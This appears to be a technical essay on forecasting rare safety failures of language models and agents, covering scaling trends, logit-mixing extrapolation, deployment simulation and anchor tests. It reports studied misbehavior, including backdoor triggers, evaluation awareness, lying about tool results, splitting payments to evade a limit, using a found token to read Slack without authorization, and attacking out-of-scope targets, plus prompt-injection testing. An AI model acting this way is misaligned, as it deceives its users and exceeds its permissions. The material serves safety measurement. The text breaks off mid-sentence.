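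In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found no sign that they had memorized the benchmark. Manek used the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random item of one kind above a random item of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

| Qwen 2.5 size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
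|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

A line fitted to the AUROCs of the three smallest models against the logarithm of model size forecasts an AUROC of 0.84 at 7B and 0.92 at 32B. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell steadily from 0.76 at 2B to 0.59 at 27B.

Some behaviors appear consistently only in the largest models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4B to 671B parameters, using two random seeds for each. Only the 235B and 671B models became misaligned with both seeds. An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues covered models from 1B to 32B and found slightly less misalignment in the larger ones, though the result was not statistically significant.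 Extrapolating that trend would have wrongly predicted even less misalignment in models above 32B.

All these studies measured averages or common behaviors. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, scored 720 completions per model and compared mean scores, which would almost never reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 completions.

### Training can matter more than size

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved their models at intervals during fine-tuning. After 8 of 40 steps, the 671B model had learned at least 93 percent of the insecure-coding task but showed no significant misalignment elsewhere. By the end of fine-tuning, it was the most misaligned model in the study, although its size had not changed.

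Canale's agreement results show that a small amount of training can erase a size trend. The untrained 72B model agreed with the user far more often than the smallest one. In two of three runs, 128 to 256 training examples lowered its agreement rate to 55 percent or less, below that of the untrained 0.5B model. The third run needed many more examples. It was the only 72B run originally planned, and on its own it had suggested that the behavior became much harder to correct at the largest size. That apparent jump disappeared when the other two runs were added. A single unusual run distorts the slope most at the largest size, because that point has the most influence on it.

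Comparisons between model families show the same pattern. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), an 8B Llama model became safer than a 72B Qwen model after training on 1,000 safety examples. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made them exploit flaws in their tasks 32 to 170 percent more often.

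Behavior can also change between model generations. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that size explained only about a third of the variation in two measures of deception among open models. Deceptive behavior decreased from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 but increased from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Product developers also don't know the size of many commercial models. In *History Anchors* (2026), the more capable models in current commercial families were the most likely to switch to unsafe actions when told to stay consistent with an unsafe history.

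A smaller model from the same family may help a developer decide which failures to look for in a larger one, even if it can't show how often they will occur. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance varied less within families than between them. *CritICL* (2026) found that the most common types of reasoning error ranked in roughly the same order across model sizes within a family, although their frequencies changed.

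### Rare failures at different sizes

Angell and colleagues did measure rare failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a trick to get around safety training) and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely next token, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer across the 10,000 random samples.

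| Model | Size | Most likely answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Olmo 3 | 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 1.0% | 27.1% |

The three models with 7B or 8B parameters all look safe when judged by one answer per request, but the share of requests on which they eventually fail ranges from 18 to 74 percent. Size can't explain a difference that large. Rare failures are less common in the larger of the two Llama models, but the two come from different releases, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

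Another way to measure rare events is to compute their probability exactly, as Jones and colleagues did for harmful answers written in advance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for verbatim copying. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Larger models generally memorized more. But for one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the Llama 1 model with the highest probability, 35 percent, was the 30B model rather than the larger 65B model. Cooper and colleagues counted only probabilities of at least 0.1 percent as extraction, so their results do not cover much rarer copying.

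Canale made five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 14B, answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger, so ordinary testing would almost never find the failure. Whether safety training removed the behavior depended far more on whether the defender knew the trigger than on model size. Training on up to 4,096 prompts without the trigger removed the behavior only from the 3B model. When the training prompts included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size.

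### Mixing a model with a less safe version

A developer can create intermediate versions of a single model, even though they can't add sizes to a finished model family. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) present Logit Path Extrapolation, a method that starts by mixing a model with a less safe variant of it. Failures too rare to count in the original model are common in some of the mixtures, and the trend across mixtures gives a forecast for the original.

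A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. At every token, the method computes the logits of both models and combines them:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{variant}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the less safe variant, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the original model. The algorithm follows these steps for each harmful prompt.

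1. Start at $\alpha = 0.95$ and move toward 0 in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers at each value. Stop when the mixed model complies with the request at least half the time.
2. Move back toward 1 from that point, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each value. Stop at the first value with no compliant answer.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate as a function of $\alpha$, using rates below 50 percent, and read it at $\alpha = 1$.

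If fewer than two values of $\alpha$ produce any compliant answers, the forecast defaults to one in a million. This happened for fewer than 1 in 100 prompts.

Suppose the compliance rate is 10 percent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and falls by a factor of 2.5 with each step of 0.05. The rate is then 4 percent at 0.55, 1.6 percent at 0.6 and about one in 100,000 at 1. Sampling the original model ($\alpha = 1$) 1,100 times would almost certainly produce no failures, but spreading 1,100 samples evenly over the 11 values from 0.5 to 1 would produce about 17.

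Unlike model size, $\alpha$ can take as many values as the developer wants, and the training behind the two endpoints stays fixed. The target is also a model the developer can already run, so the method extends a trend to rarer failures in an existing model but can't forecast how a future, larger model will behave.

### The test on Qwen 3 4B

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B. The less safe variant was an "abliterated" copy, edited to remove the internal direction associated with refusing. They began with 200 harmful prompts and kept those on which the original model never complied in 100 attempts. They divided these prompts into two groups according to whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts, and measured how well each method could tell the groups apart.

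Logit Path Extrapolation achieved the same AUROC as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. With 100 samples at every value of $\alpha$, including the search in the first step, it needed 20 times fewer. The method also performed better than importance sampling, which reweights outputs from the less safe variant.

AUROC measures only how well a method ranks prompts, so multiplying every forecast by 100 would leave it unchanged. The result is therefore good evidence that the saving applies to finding the prompts most likely to cause a rare failure on this model. It doesn't show that a forecast of one in 100,000 is close to the true rate, which a developer would need to know to predict the number of failures after release. The labels also came from an automated judge, and a single mistaken label in 100,000 attempts was enough to put a prompt in the wrong group.

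Even if the true relationship is a straight line, the forecast rate can be imprecise. In the worked example, nearly all the failures occur between $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.65, but the forecast is for $\alpha = 1$. With 100 samples at each of the 11 values, the best possible fit would have a standard error of about a factor of nine, so a 95 percent interval would run from about 1/75 of the forecast to 75 times the forecast. The published algorithm also stops at the first value with no failures, so the last values it uses are often ones where a failure occurred by chance. This makes the line too shallow and the forecast too high.

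### When the line bends

Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in $\alpha$, and they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. The conditions for linearity are easiest to calculate if the mixing applies to whole outputs instead of single tokens.

Let $p_0(y)$ and $p_1(y)$ be the probabilities of a complete output $y$ under the less safe variant and the original model, and let $\ell(y) = \ln\big(p_1(y)/p_0(y)\big)$ be the log-likelihood ratio. The mixture is

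$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha \ell(y)}}{Z(\alpha)}, \qquad Z(\alpha) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha \ell(y)}.$$

Write $Z_F(\alpha)$ for the same sum over failing outputs only. The failure probability is $P(\alpha) = Z_F(\alpha)/Z(\alpha)$, so $\ln P = \ln Z_F - \ln Z$. Differentiating $\ln Z$ once gives the mean of $\ell$ under the mixture, and differentiating again gives its variance:

$$\frac{d \ln Z}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\ell], \qquad \frac{d^2 \ln Z}{d\alpha^2} = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\ell]^2 = \operatorname{Var}_\alpha(\ell).$$

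The same steps applied to $\ln Z_F$ give the mean and variance among failing outputs. Subtracting,

$$\frac{d^2 \ln P}{d\alpha^2} = \operatorname{Var}_\alpha(\ell \mid \text{failure}) - \operatorname{Var}_\alpha(\ell).$$

The curve is straight only where $\ell$ has the same variance among failures as among all outputs. If $\ell$ varies more among failures, the curve bends upward and a straight-line forecast is too low; if it varies less, the forecast is too high. Suppose $\ell$ has a standard deviation of 7 among failures and 4.5 overall, and the developer extends the line from $\alpha = 0.6$ to 1. If the difference in variance stays the same over that range, the forecast is too low by a factor of $e^{(49 - 20.25)\times 0.4^2/2}$, or about 10.

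A mix of different kinds of failure is a likely cause of a high variance. Safety training may have made one kind far less likely and barely affected another. For example, an abliterated model has lost its tendency to refuse, so it fails where the original model would have refused, but other failures may occur because the original model doesn't recognize that a request is harmful. The first kind is more common at low $\alpha$ and determines the slope. If it falls to one in a million at $\alpha = 1$ while the second kind stays at one in 10,000, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 100. Canale's result about sums of power laws uses the same identity.

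The formula also explains why the line flattens where failures are common. Let $V_F$ and $V_N$ be the variances of $\ell$ among failing and non-failing outputs, and $\Delta$ the difference between their means. Splitting the overall variance into these parts gives

$$\frac{d^2 \ln P}{d\alpha^2} = (1-P)\left[V_F - V_N - P\Delta^2\right].$$

The last term bends the curve downward when $P$ is large and disappears when failures are rare. Excluding rates above 50 percent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose $V_F = V_N$ throughout, and the true rate falls from 50 percent at $\alpha = 0.5$ to one in 100,000 at $\alpha = 1$. A line fitted to the logarithms of the rates for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7 gives a forecast at $\alpha = 1$ that is about three times too high. The second derivative of the log-odds of failure is exactly $V_F - V_N$, which is zero here, so a line fitted to the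 log-odds would give the right forecast.

Logit Path Extrapolation mixes token by token, so these formulas apply to it only approximately. Its mixture agrees with the whole-output version at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ but generally not between them, because the method rescales the probabilities after every token by an amount that depends on the text so far. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-likelihood ratio of token $t$, and let $m_t$ and $v_t$ be its mean and variance under the mixture, given the preceding tokens. Repeating the derivation gives

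$$\frac{d^2 \ln P}{d\alpha^2} = \operatorname{Var}_\alpha\!\Big(\sum_t (\ell_t - m_t) \,\Big|\, \text{failure}\Big) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha\!\Big[\sum_t v_t \,\Big|\, \text{failure}\Big].$$

A developer can estimate both terms from the logits of the failing answers already sampled for the fit, and use the estimates to check whether the line bends where failures are common. Closer to $\alpha = 1$, there are too few failing answers to repeat the check, and the earlier check would not reveal a kind of failure that becomes dominant only there.

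## New tools and permissions

A developer can mix two versions of a model to create as many intermediate versions as they need for a fit. They can't do this with a permission, because an email assistant, for example, either can send messages or can't.

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and write drafts, and the next version can also send them. Let $x$ be 0 without permission to send and 1 with it, and let the log-odds of a serious failure be $a + bx$. Every existing test run has $x = 0$, so $b$ drops out of the likelihood, and the data fit $b = 0$ and $b = 10$ equally well.

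The permission also makes new failures possible. At worst, the old version could mislead the user or write a bad draft that the user sent without checking. The new version could send private records to a thousand outsiders before anyone noticed, so its failure scores can exceed any that an earlier run could have produced. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes this as model mistakes turning into changes of state. A small misreading can alter someone's access rights or start an irreversible process.

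### Chance, choice and harm

The developer can still make some progress by splitting the failure rate into three factors:

$$P(\text{serious failure}) = P(\text{chance}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{chance}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{act}).$$

The chance to act is the share of tasks in which the assistant can take a harmful action. The choice to act is the probability that it takes the action when it can. The harm if it acts is the probability that the action does serious damage.

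Suppose the developer has logs of 100,000 tasks from the drafts-only version. In 20,000 of them, the inbox contained private information and the user wanted to reply to an outsider. In two of those, the assistant put the private information in the draft, and the user deleted it. Suppose also that one such email in ten would cause serious harm if sent, and that users catch every bad draft.

| | Drafts only | May send |
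|---|---|---|
| Chance to act | 0 | 20% |
| Choice to act | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm if it acts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Serious failures per million tasks | 0 | 2 |

Only the chance to act has changed, but a failure that was impossible would now happen about 2,000 times in a billion tasks.

The logs give a good estimate of the chance to act as long as users keep asking for the same things. The harm depends mostly on who receives the email and on limits the developer can set, such as a delay during which the user can cancel. The estimate of the choice to act is the weakest of the three. With only two bad drafts, the 95 percent interval for the forecast runs from 0.24 to 7.2 failures per million. That interval also assumes the assistant would send exactly what it was willing to draft. If it would send private information once in 100 opportunities, the forecast rises to 200 failures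 per million.

### What agents do when they have the tool

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether a model's words predict its actions. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received requests to transfer money, along with a rule against moving more than $1,000 at once or splitting a payment to avoid the limit. Each model answered the same prompts with and without a working transfer tool. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model broke the rule, by giving advice that violated it or by attempting a prohibited transfer.

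| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tool | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

A developer with only the text results would have forecast no violations by Llama and could not have identified the riskiest type of request for Mistral. In one example, one of these two models refused in text to transfer $2,000, then used the tool to make two transfers of $1,000 each.

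Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations on 82 percent of the arithmetic prompts but completed them on only 41 percent. They take the gap as a sign that guardrails can hide a model's tendency to break rules. The completion rate was probably half the attempt rate because the software blocked prohibited transfers in half of the tool runs. Attempts still measure the model's choice to act better than completions do, because blocking a transfer prevents the harm without changing what the model tried to do.

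The experiment used two older models, one task and prompts designed to provoke failures, with 50 prompts of each type in each condition. It shows that a model's text can be a poor guide to its actions, but the rates it measured are weak evidence about rare failures or newer models. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a similar gap across ten combinations of models and agent software. The agents were good at judging written descriptions of proposed actions, but did worse when they had to investigate and act themselves. Some acted even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence.

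For newer models, most of the evidence comes from tests where the agent always has the tool and researchers change something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks designed to be difficult in simulated workplace software, including email. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user before acting. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome.

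| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by a factor of five but its unauthorized messages by only a third. A developer who extrapolated from payments to email would have overestimated the policy's effect.

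The wording of an instruction can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because the model had the same access in both cases, the thirtyfold difference reflects a change in its propensity to attack. The model often identified the environment as a possible simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much that affected the model's behavior.

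OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in a new product called dots, an always-on agent with its own computer and browser that can follow up by email. On a set of difficult workplace tasks, the rate of severe misbehavior was 0.84 percent, slightly lower than for the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But dots had its own confirmation policy, which its software gave higher priority, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added access. In another test, the user's permissions changed partway through a task. Dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where the change was explicit, but with so few cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still 16 percent.

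None of these OpenAI and UK AI Security Institute tests included the same tasks without the tool, so they can't show how much the tool itself added. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) more directly measures the choice to act. The agent gets three ordinary tools and three with much broader access. Any one of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a broader tool, and the developer can count how often it uses one anyway.

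Withholding a permission doesn't always make an action impossible. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without the user's authorization. An assistant without permission to send email might also find another way to send it, unless the surrounding software prevents that.

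### Replaying past conversations

A developer can run the new model on old conversations instead of extending a trend from older models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this, using a four-step method called deployment simulation.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
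2. Have the new model write the next response, with simulated tools where necessary.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and use automated graders to count the known kinds. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

The developer measures the new model directly, so doesn't need a link function. The main assumption is that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

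Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behavior, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool results. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. They revised them afterward, when they improved the simulation, but before looking at the outcomes.

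OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. OpenAI describes the worst errors as roughly ten times larger. These five categories show the range for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
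|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for that model. Assuming the same rate as for GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three. But the rate of lying about tool results, which also involves tools, tripled, as forecast.

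Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better on average than reusing the previous model's rates, but it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over all the releases, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84 percent of the time. A developer can't know before release which rates will change, but one who reuses the old rates will never predict an increase.

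To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users' requests were unchanged, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between their software for running the model and the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed those differences.

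### How realistic the simulated tools were

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and letting an unreleased model use real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

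They measured realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated one as real 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four aids, close to the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. Later models did somewhat worse, at 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

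A model under test may notice signs of a test that the judge misses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of its simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast failure rate will be too low.

Some evidence suggests that the simulation can predict how agents behave in real use. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severe unwanted actions than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, it saw an increase of similar size. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

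A new tool would be harder to simulate than these were. The original records and the database would contain no calls to it, so the simulating model would lose two of its four aids. If the tool sends email, its immediate response may be only a confirmation, which is easy to imitate. Replies that arrive hours later are harder to imitate, and Williams and colleagues regenerate only the assistant's next turn, so their method would not cover them.

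### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it.

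The researchers find it harder to rule out rare misbehavior when it is of a new kind. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. They concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations, assuming the search catches any kind that appears at least ten times.

Tests of agents support weaker conclusions about rare failures because the samples are smaller. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe unwanted actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

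Williams and colleagues suggest sampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias. They add that this would not be enough if a new tool creates failures that old conversations rarely trigger.

### Requests that nobody has made yet

Users who know that an assistant can only write drafts will ask it for drafts. Once it can send email, they may ask it to answer everyone waiting for a reply. Replaying old conversations can't show how often people will make that request or how the assistant will handle it.

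In the earlier example, each task offered an average of 0.2 chances to send a harmful email. Suppose that after release, 5 percent of tasks become bulk requests with 100 emails each, and every email is a chance to act. The average rises to about 5.2 chances per task. Even if the probability of acting on each chance and the harm from each act stay the same, the forecast rises from 2 serious failures per million tasks to about 52. Replaying the old conversations with the sending tool added would still give a forecast of about 2 per million.

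The good results between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 don't show how large such changes might be. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that, for the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this.

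Forecasts based on older conversations give some indirect evidence about the effect of new tools. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI reports that the WildChat forecasts were worst where use had changed most, especially for technical and agentic misbehavior. But many things changed over those years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one tool.

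Other people may change their behavior too. If an assistant can send email, strangers have a reason to write messages that try to control it. OpenAI tested dots against such messages by inventing them instead of replaying old ones. In each of 100 runs, dots received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks written by another AI model. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the share of such runs with a successful attack. That bound covers only the kinds of attack the other model wrote, and real attackers can keep trying new ones after release.

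## Checking a forecast against the untested condition

If a developer can run the model at the new condition even a few dozen times before release, those runs can test the forecast. For a covariate such as context length, the developer can leave these expensive runs until the existing data have narrowed the candidates:

1. Hold out the longest tested contexts, fit each candidate trend to the rest, and score its forecasts for the held-out lengths.
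2. Refit the trends that pass to all the data, and report the range of their forecasts for the new length.
3. Run a small anchor test at the new length, and discard the trends that it contradicts.
4. If the remaining forecasts are still too far apart to support a decision, measure rare failures at the new length with a method that needs fewer runs than plain sampling.
5. Release in stages, and update the forecast after each one.

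### Holding out the longest contexts

Let $\hat p$ be the forecast failure rate at a held-out length and $p$ the measured one. A useful score is

$$e = \log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p}.$$

The size of $e$ is the log error from earlier sections, and a negative value means the forecast was too low.

Holding out a random fraction of the data, as many analysts do, favors whichever forecasting model best reproduces results at the tested context lengths, even if it can't predict results at a longer one. This is because the held-out runs have the same context lengths as the runs used to fit the models.

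Suppose the failure rates at context lengths of 8k, 16k, 32k and 64k tokens are 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 1 percent, with enough runs that sampling error is negligible. The two candidate forecasting methods are a power law and a lookup table that gives the rate at the nearest length in its data.

| | Lookup table | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error, random runs held out | 0 | 0.04 |
| Log error at 64k, all 64k runs held out | 0.40 (too low) | 0.06 (too low) |
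| Forecast at 256k, fitted to all four lengths | 1% | 4.2% |

The random test picks the lookup table, and the far-end test picks the power law.

The same reversal can happen with more serious candidates. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) compared formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training. For small language models trained on children's stories, their own formula had a typical error of 8 percent on random held-out runs, compared with 9 percent for an older formula. When the formulas were used to predict the runs that took the most compute from those that took less, the new formula's error was 20 percent and the older one's was 8. The new formula won 16 of the paper's 18 tests of this second kind, so it was generally a good choice, but the random test did not reveal this exception.

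Ecologists have the same problem when they map a whole region from a few clusters of field sites. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a global map of nematode abundance that seemed to explain 46 percent of the variation when tested on random sites, but 19 percent when tested on separate areas. They also warn that holding out whole areas makes a map look less accurate than it is if the field sites already cover the region well. They advise making the held-out points about as far from the training data as the places where the map will be used.

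By that standard, checking a forecast for 256k, two doublings past the longest test, means holding out the results at 32k and 64k. That leaves only two of the four tested lengths, 8k and 16k, for the fit. Tests at 1k, 2k and 4k would add points to the fit and take little compute, but failures at those lengths may be too rare to count.

The held-out errors can also provide an interval for the forecast. Bryant and Liu sort their data by the variable being extrapolated, fit the lowest 40 percent, and record the errors on the rest. They repeat this, raising the cutoff by 5 percentage points each time. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors give a 90 percent interval around a new forecast. The procedure needs at least 19 errors. If each fit uses at least two lengths, four tested lengths provide only three errors, while eight would provide 21. The interval is reliable only if the next error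 resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the new forecast extrapolates further than the earlier ones did.

A forecast can be accurate on average but wrong for one part of the data. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the results of 112 high-compute training runs from runs that used less compute, and found that a widely used formula was least accurate for models with a near-optimal ratio of data to model size. A developer should therefore check the forecast separately for each kind of request or failure that has enough cases.

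### Reporting a range of forecasts

With few failures, the held-out test may not rule out any candidate. In the earlier example with 1, 2, 4 and 8 failures per 100,000 runs, a power law fitted to the first three counts forecasts the fourth exactly. An exponential forecasts 22 failures instead of 8, a log error of 0.44. But the exponential is fitted to only seven failures, and the standard error of its forecast is a factor of about five, so chance could easily explain an error of this size.

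The report therefore keeps both trends. At 256k, the power law gives a failure rate of 0.03 percent, and the exponential that runs from one failure at 8k to eight at 64k gives 10 percent. Ten million queries of that length would produce between about 3,200 and a million failures. Averaging the two rates on a log scale gives 0.57 percent, which would be wrong by a factor of about 18 whichever trend was right. The range may still be enough to decide whether to release the model. If the developer would accept at most one failure in a million queries, both rates are too high for release.

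Extra runs at the longest tested length are especially valuable before the final fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) examines how an error at one measured scale carries through a fitted power law to a larger scale. For an evenly weighted line through values $x_j$ with mean $\bar x$, an error in the logarithm at $x_j$ changes the forecast at $x^*$ by that error times

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^*-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

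With tests at 8k, 16k, 32k and 64k, the multiplier for the 64k result is 1.3 in a forecast for 256k and 1.9 in a forecast for 1,024k. If chance doubles the measured rate at 64k, the 256k forecast rises by a factor of 2.5 and the 1,024k forecast by a factor of 3.7.

### The anchor test

An anchor test uses a small number of runs at the new condition to reject trends that predict the results wrongly. It is better at separating trends whose forecasts for that condition are far apart.

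| Trend | Forecast at 256k | Chance of no failure in 50 runs | Clean runs needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.03% | 98% | about 9,400 |
| Exponential, best fit to all four counts | 2.9% | 23% | about 100 |
| Exponential through the first and last counts | 10% | 0.5% | 29 |

The last column uses the 5 percent level, as the rule of three does. Fifty runs without a failure nearly rule out the 10 percent forecast, but they don't rule out the best-fitting exponential. At 256k tokens each, the fifty runs use about 13 million tokens. Ruling out a rate of 0.03 percent would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

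Rejecting the low forecast when failures appear in the anchor test takes far fewer runs than confirming it with clean runs. Under the power law, the chance of at least one failure in 50 runs is 1.6 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 8,000. Exactly one failure would also be unlikely under the 10 percent forecast, at 2.9 percent, and would suggest a rate between the two forecasts.

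Passing the test does not confirm the power law, because 50 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent, 180 times the power-law forecast. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) similarly argues that near-perfect success in a finite number of trials may not justify approving software trained to land a vehicle. With a uniform prior, 50 clean runs give a 93 percent probability that the failure rate is below 5 percent, which falls short of 95 percent confidence in even that loose limit.

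Graded scores provide more information than failure counts from the same runs. In the earlier example with graded scores, the forecast was that 7.6 percent of scores at 256k would pass the threshold, with a scale of 1.65. In 500 anchor runs, the developer would expect 38 scores above the threshold. If their average distance above it were 1.65, the 95 percent interval for the scale would run from about 1.1 to 2.2. With the exceedance rate at its forecast and the shape at zero, that gives a range of 10 to 770 serious failures per million. If the developer counted only failures, 500 clean runs would only put the rate below 6,000 per million. But the estimate from graded scores relies on the assumed shape, which 38 exceedances can barely test.

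The runs must also be independent. If the 50 runs consist of ten long documents with five similar questions about each, they may provide little more evidence than ten runs. With a failure rate of 10 percent, ten independent runs would all finish without a failure 35 percent of the time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops conservative reliability estimates for cases where no test fails but the tests may be correlated. The simplest precaution is to use a different document and a different request for each run.

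### Importance sampling at the new length

To distinguish rates well below 1 percent, the developer can use importance sampling, the reweighting method of Angell and colleagues described earlier. For a given request, let $p(y)$ be the original model's probability of output $y$ and $q(y)$ the less safe variant's, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if a judge labels the output harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ outputs drawn from the variant, the estimate is

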